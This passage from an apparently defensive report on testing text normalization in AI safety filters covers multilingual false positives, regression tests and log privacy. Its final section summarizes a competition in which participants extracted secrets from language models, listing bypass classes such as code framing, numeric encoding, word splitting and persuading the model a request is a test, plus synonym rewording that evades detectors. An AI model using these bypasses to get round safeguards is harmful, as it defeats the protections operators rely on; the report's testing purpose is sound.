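A team that tested Nemotron only in English and French would have found almost nothing wrong, yet the share of harmless actions blocked would have been nearly 5 percentage points higher for its German users. Gemini gave identical verdicts even when Demirkiran and Ernstberger withheld the request altogether, so its perfect row reflects ignoring the translations more than coping with them. The study measures the effect of language, not of cleaning, but its design would also suit a test of cleaning. A team could keep the message fixed, switch the cleaner on and off, and compare the flags in each language.

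Such a test needs ordinary text in each language. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) produced safe and unsafe items directly in 13 language settings instead of translating them from English, and matched many unsafe requests with a safe one on the same subject. This is a good model for a false-positive set, but for Unicode work it lacks Persian, Hindi, Malayalam and Sinhala, which are among the languages that a careless cleaner damages most. Language models wrote the items, so the text may not reproduce the missing joiners and mixed keyboards of real users. Human annotators agreed with the labels only 81.6 percent of the time on average, so the set can't be used to detect an error rate of 0.1 percent.

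Harmless examples in every script also matter for training. An early version of HaloGuard flagged harmless Chinese text because of its script. A classifier can learn this error if a language appears in its training data mainly as a disguise for harmful requests.

### Keeping the tests current

A pipeline that passes today can fail after an update that nobody connects with text handling.

| Change | What may go wrong | What to run again |
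|---|---|---|
| New Unicode version | Look-alike mappings change, and old tables don't know new characters | Pairs of strings, after rebuilding stored skeletons |
| New version of a text library | Default settings or cleaning rules change | Comparison of the three versions |
| New model or tokenizer | The model normalizes differently, or reads altered text that the old one couldn't | Tokenizer parity and comprehension tests |
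| New classifier or threshold | Errors shift between languages | Ordinary text, by language |

The Unicode Consortium says that stability between versions of its security data is "never guaranteed", and the files' format and location also change. Version 9.0 split one data file into two, version 13.0 changed the spelling of some property names, and version 17.0 moved the files to a different folder. A script that fails silently when it can't find the new folder could leave the filter using an old look-alike table for years. The filter should record which version it has loaded, and a test should compare that with the version the team expects.

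It is safest to change one component at a time and keep the previous version running alongside the new one for a while. The team can then send the same harmless strings through both versions and review the verdicts that changed. If the team replaces the model and the classifier on the same day, it won't be able to tell from those verdicts which replacement caused the changes.

### What to log

Logs can reveal cases the team didn't think to test, but they also contain private messages, so the advice in *Unvalidated Trust* to log dropped code points needs some limits. A run of tag characters can spell out a sentence, and a log that lists them in order stores that sentence. Routine monitoring needs only the type, number and position of the characters, along with the filter's verdict, the message's language and the software versions. A random number is a safer identifier for each entry than a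 hash of the message, because anyone with access to the log can hash likely short messages and look for a match.

Counts like these are enough to answer most of the questions in this section, such as whether flags are concentrated in one language, whether a rule has stopped matching, and whether removals jumped after an update. But somebody has to read the message to judge whether a particular flag was correct. To make this possible, a team can keep a small sample in a restricted log with a deletion date, or collect text from volunteers. The Dari survey asked for consent and removed names and places from the answers, which is a reasonable standard for text this personal.

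### What normalization can't reach

All of these tests concern text whose characters changed while its words stayed the same, but people can also change the words. In a 2024 competition held for SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, participants tried to extract a secret from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The defences were the models' instructions, a Python filter and a second language model acting as a filter. Maloyan, who won a prize for attacks there, sorted the successful bypasses into four classes: presenting a request as program code, writing characters as numbers, splitting words into pieces, and persuading the model that the request belonged to a legitimate test.

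Maloyan concludes that normalizing the input neutralizes the first three classes but not the last, which works through meaning. This normalization is much broader than Unicode's. It includes rewriting code into a standard layout, decoding numbers and joining fragments, none of which NFC or NFKC does. A team that applies only NFKC and cites this result would be claiming far more than the result supports. The three layers together cut the success rate from about 90 percent to between 15 and 25 percent, but that figure doesn't show how much normalization contributed.

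Character cleaning also can't undo plain rewording, because every character in the reworded text is already correct. Shill and Nandi replaced about a fifth of the words in each document with synonyms and then ran their cleaner, which restored none of the documents. On a scale where 1 means identical to the original, the altered texts scored 0.689 before cleaning and 0.688 after it. Binoculars, a detector of machine-written text, caught 74 percent of the original documents but only 30 percent of the reworded ones. Synonyms may affect a safety classifier less, since it classifies a text by the request it contains rather than by how predictable its words are. The two trained classifiers in the study also lost less than Binoculars did.

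A filter could pass every test of Unicode handling and still miss the same request in different words. Rewording therefore needs its own tests, with results reported separately, because a combined score would hide this failure.
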